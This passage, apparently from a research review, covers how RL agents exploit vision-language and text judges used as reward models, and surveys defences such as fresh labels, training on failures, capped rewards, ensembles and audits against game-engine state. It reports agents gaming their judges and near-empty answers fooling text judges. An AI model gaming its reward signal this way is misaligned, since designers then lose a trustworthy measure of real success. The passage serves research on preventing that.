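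The available evidence therefore doesn't show whether VLM judges or text judges are easier to exploit. Agents have exploited both without being told to. A VLM judge is probably the riskier choice when the agent starts from scratch, controls the camera and trains without supervision. If the engine records what happened, though, a game's designer has a better chance of noticing the exploit.

### Defences

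There is fairly good evidence for collecting fresh labels on current play, which the Pong agent's reward model lacked. Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons raised the ground-truth score and reduced over-optimisation. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times did not help.

The gains diminish quickly, however. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated this kind of experiment with up to 300,000 comparisons and a ground-truth model of 70 billion parameters. The achievable improvement grew roughly in proportion to

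$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\ K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence that the designer allows. If the policy can move as far as it likes, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit by a factor of only 1.4. If the designer has few comparisons, allowing the policy to move further brings no more real improvement and risks over-optimisation. The theory behind the formula assumes a set of comparisons chosen without any knowledge of how good the items are. Labels on current play may therefore be worth more than it predicts.

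New labels also can't correct the judge's own consistent mistakes, which training on failures addresses more directly. When Schroeder and colleagues trained a version of SOLE-R1 without real failures, reward hacking increased substantially, even though they kept artificial failures made by running parts of expert videos backwards. *Better Reward Models for Robots* describes a similar approach in RoboReward, where failures were created from successful videos by changing the instruction or cutting the video short. A robot trained with the resulting judge put a toy on a towel 50% of the time, compared with 10% with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 as the judge and 75% with rewards from a person. For opening a drawer, the figures were 80%, 45% and 90%. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that text judges also became much more robust after further training on near-empty answers.

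Another defence limits how much an error can earn. Huang and colleagues pay a reward only once for each instruction, and only when the similarity score passes a threshold that they set using examples of real success. They also reduce the reward for instructions that the judge recognises too often:

$$r = \max(m - p,\ 0)$$

Here $m$ is 1 if the score passes the threshold and 0 otherwise, and $p$ is the share of recent steps at which it passed. If the judge detects "climb the ladder" at 30% of steps, the agent earns 0.7 for it instead of 1.

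For the judge of the current frame, the correction tripled the score in Minigrid from 12.4 to 37.5 and raised it slightly in Montezuma's Revenge, but lowered it in Crafter from 9.4 to 8.0. A fair test of the judge also has to include the novelty reward. Adding the corrected judge to that reward raised the score in Montezuma's Revenge from 0.174 to 0.267, made little difference in Minigrid, and lowered the score in Crafter from 19.7 to 11.0. The correction made the judge less harmful, but adding the judge clearly helped in only one of the three games.

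The evidence that ensembles help is weaker for VLM judges than for judges of text. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which ensembles, or deliberately pessimistic scores, reduced over-optimisation in text. An ensemble helps if its members make different mistakes, but combining VLM judges brought little benefit in the computer-use tests or in Schmid and Frosio's Trackmania tests. Neither study trained an agent against the ensemble, so they don't show how well it would resist exploitation. Reward models trained on the same judge's labels also share that judge's errors.

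Asking each question in both orders helped VLM-AR3L's agents, but it removes only order bias. With text judges, *Judging the Judges* found that asking in both orders lowered the accuracy of three models by 6.5 to 11.1 percentage points on pairs designed to mislead the judge. The method also doesn't protect against a misleading view, which looks just as convincing in either position.

Rewriting the judge's instructions has had mixed results. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports six rounds of changes to a judge of code quality, tested against expert labels for 54 software projects. Stricter definitions and rules for known defects did not improve agreement with the experts. In the last round, the judge had to write its reasons before its score, and exact agreement rose by 9.3 percentage points to 51.9%, or five more projects.

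Gumbsch and colleagues got better results from an automatic search for instructions. Over three runs on the real robot, it raised success by about 20% compared with the original instruction after around 100 episodes. Some of the resulting instructions are odd. One described a blue stick as red, apparently because the VLM perceived the scene that way. The researchers warn that such an instruction may fit the recorded demonstrations too closely and stop working if the scene looks different in training.

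Designers of chat models often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the ground-truth reward as stopping training early. Stopping early is simpler, but it requires knowing when the ground-truth reward peaks, which the judged reward doesn't show.

An audit against the game engine's state can show when an agent is exploiting the judge. The robot experiments detected reward hacking in a similar way, by comparing the judged reward with a measure of success that the agent never trained on. Designers can use such an audit to decide when to stop training and which attempts to use as new examples of failure, but it doesn't prevent exploitation.

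The designer should mainly audit the attempts that the judge rewarded. With the error rates from the earlier example, 100 randomly chosen attempts would include about five false successes, while 100 rewarded attempts would include about 73. The audit has to continue during training, because an agent may find a new exploit after the designer removes an old one.

If the designer uses the audit to choose the best version of the agent, they need new episodes to measure that version's performance fairly. People should also watch some of the attempts that pass, since the engine's check can be wrong too, as the hallucinated oracle showed. In many games, a program can verify only some of the tasks. The judge's error rate on those tasks is the best available estimate for the others, but it may be too low, because tasks that are hard to check with a program may also be hard to judge from video.
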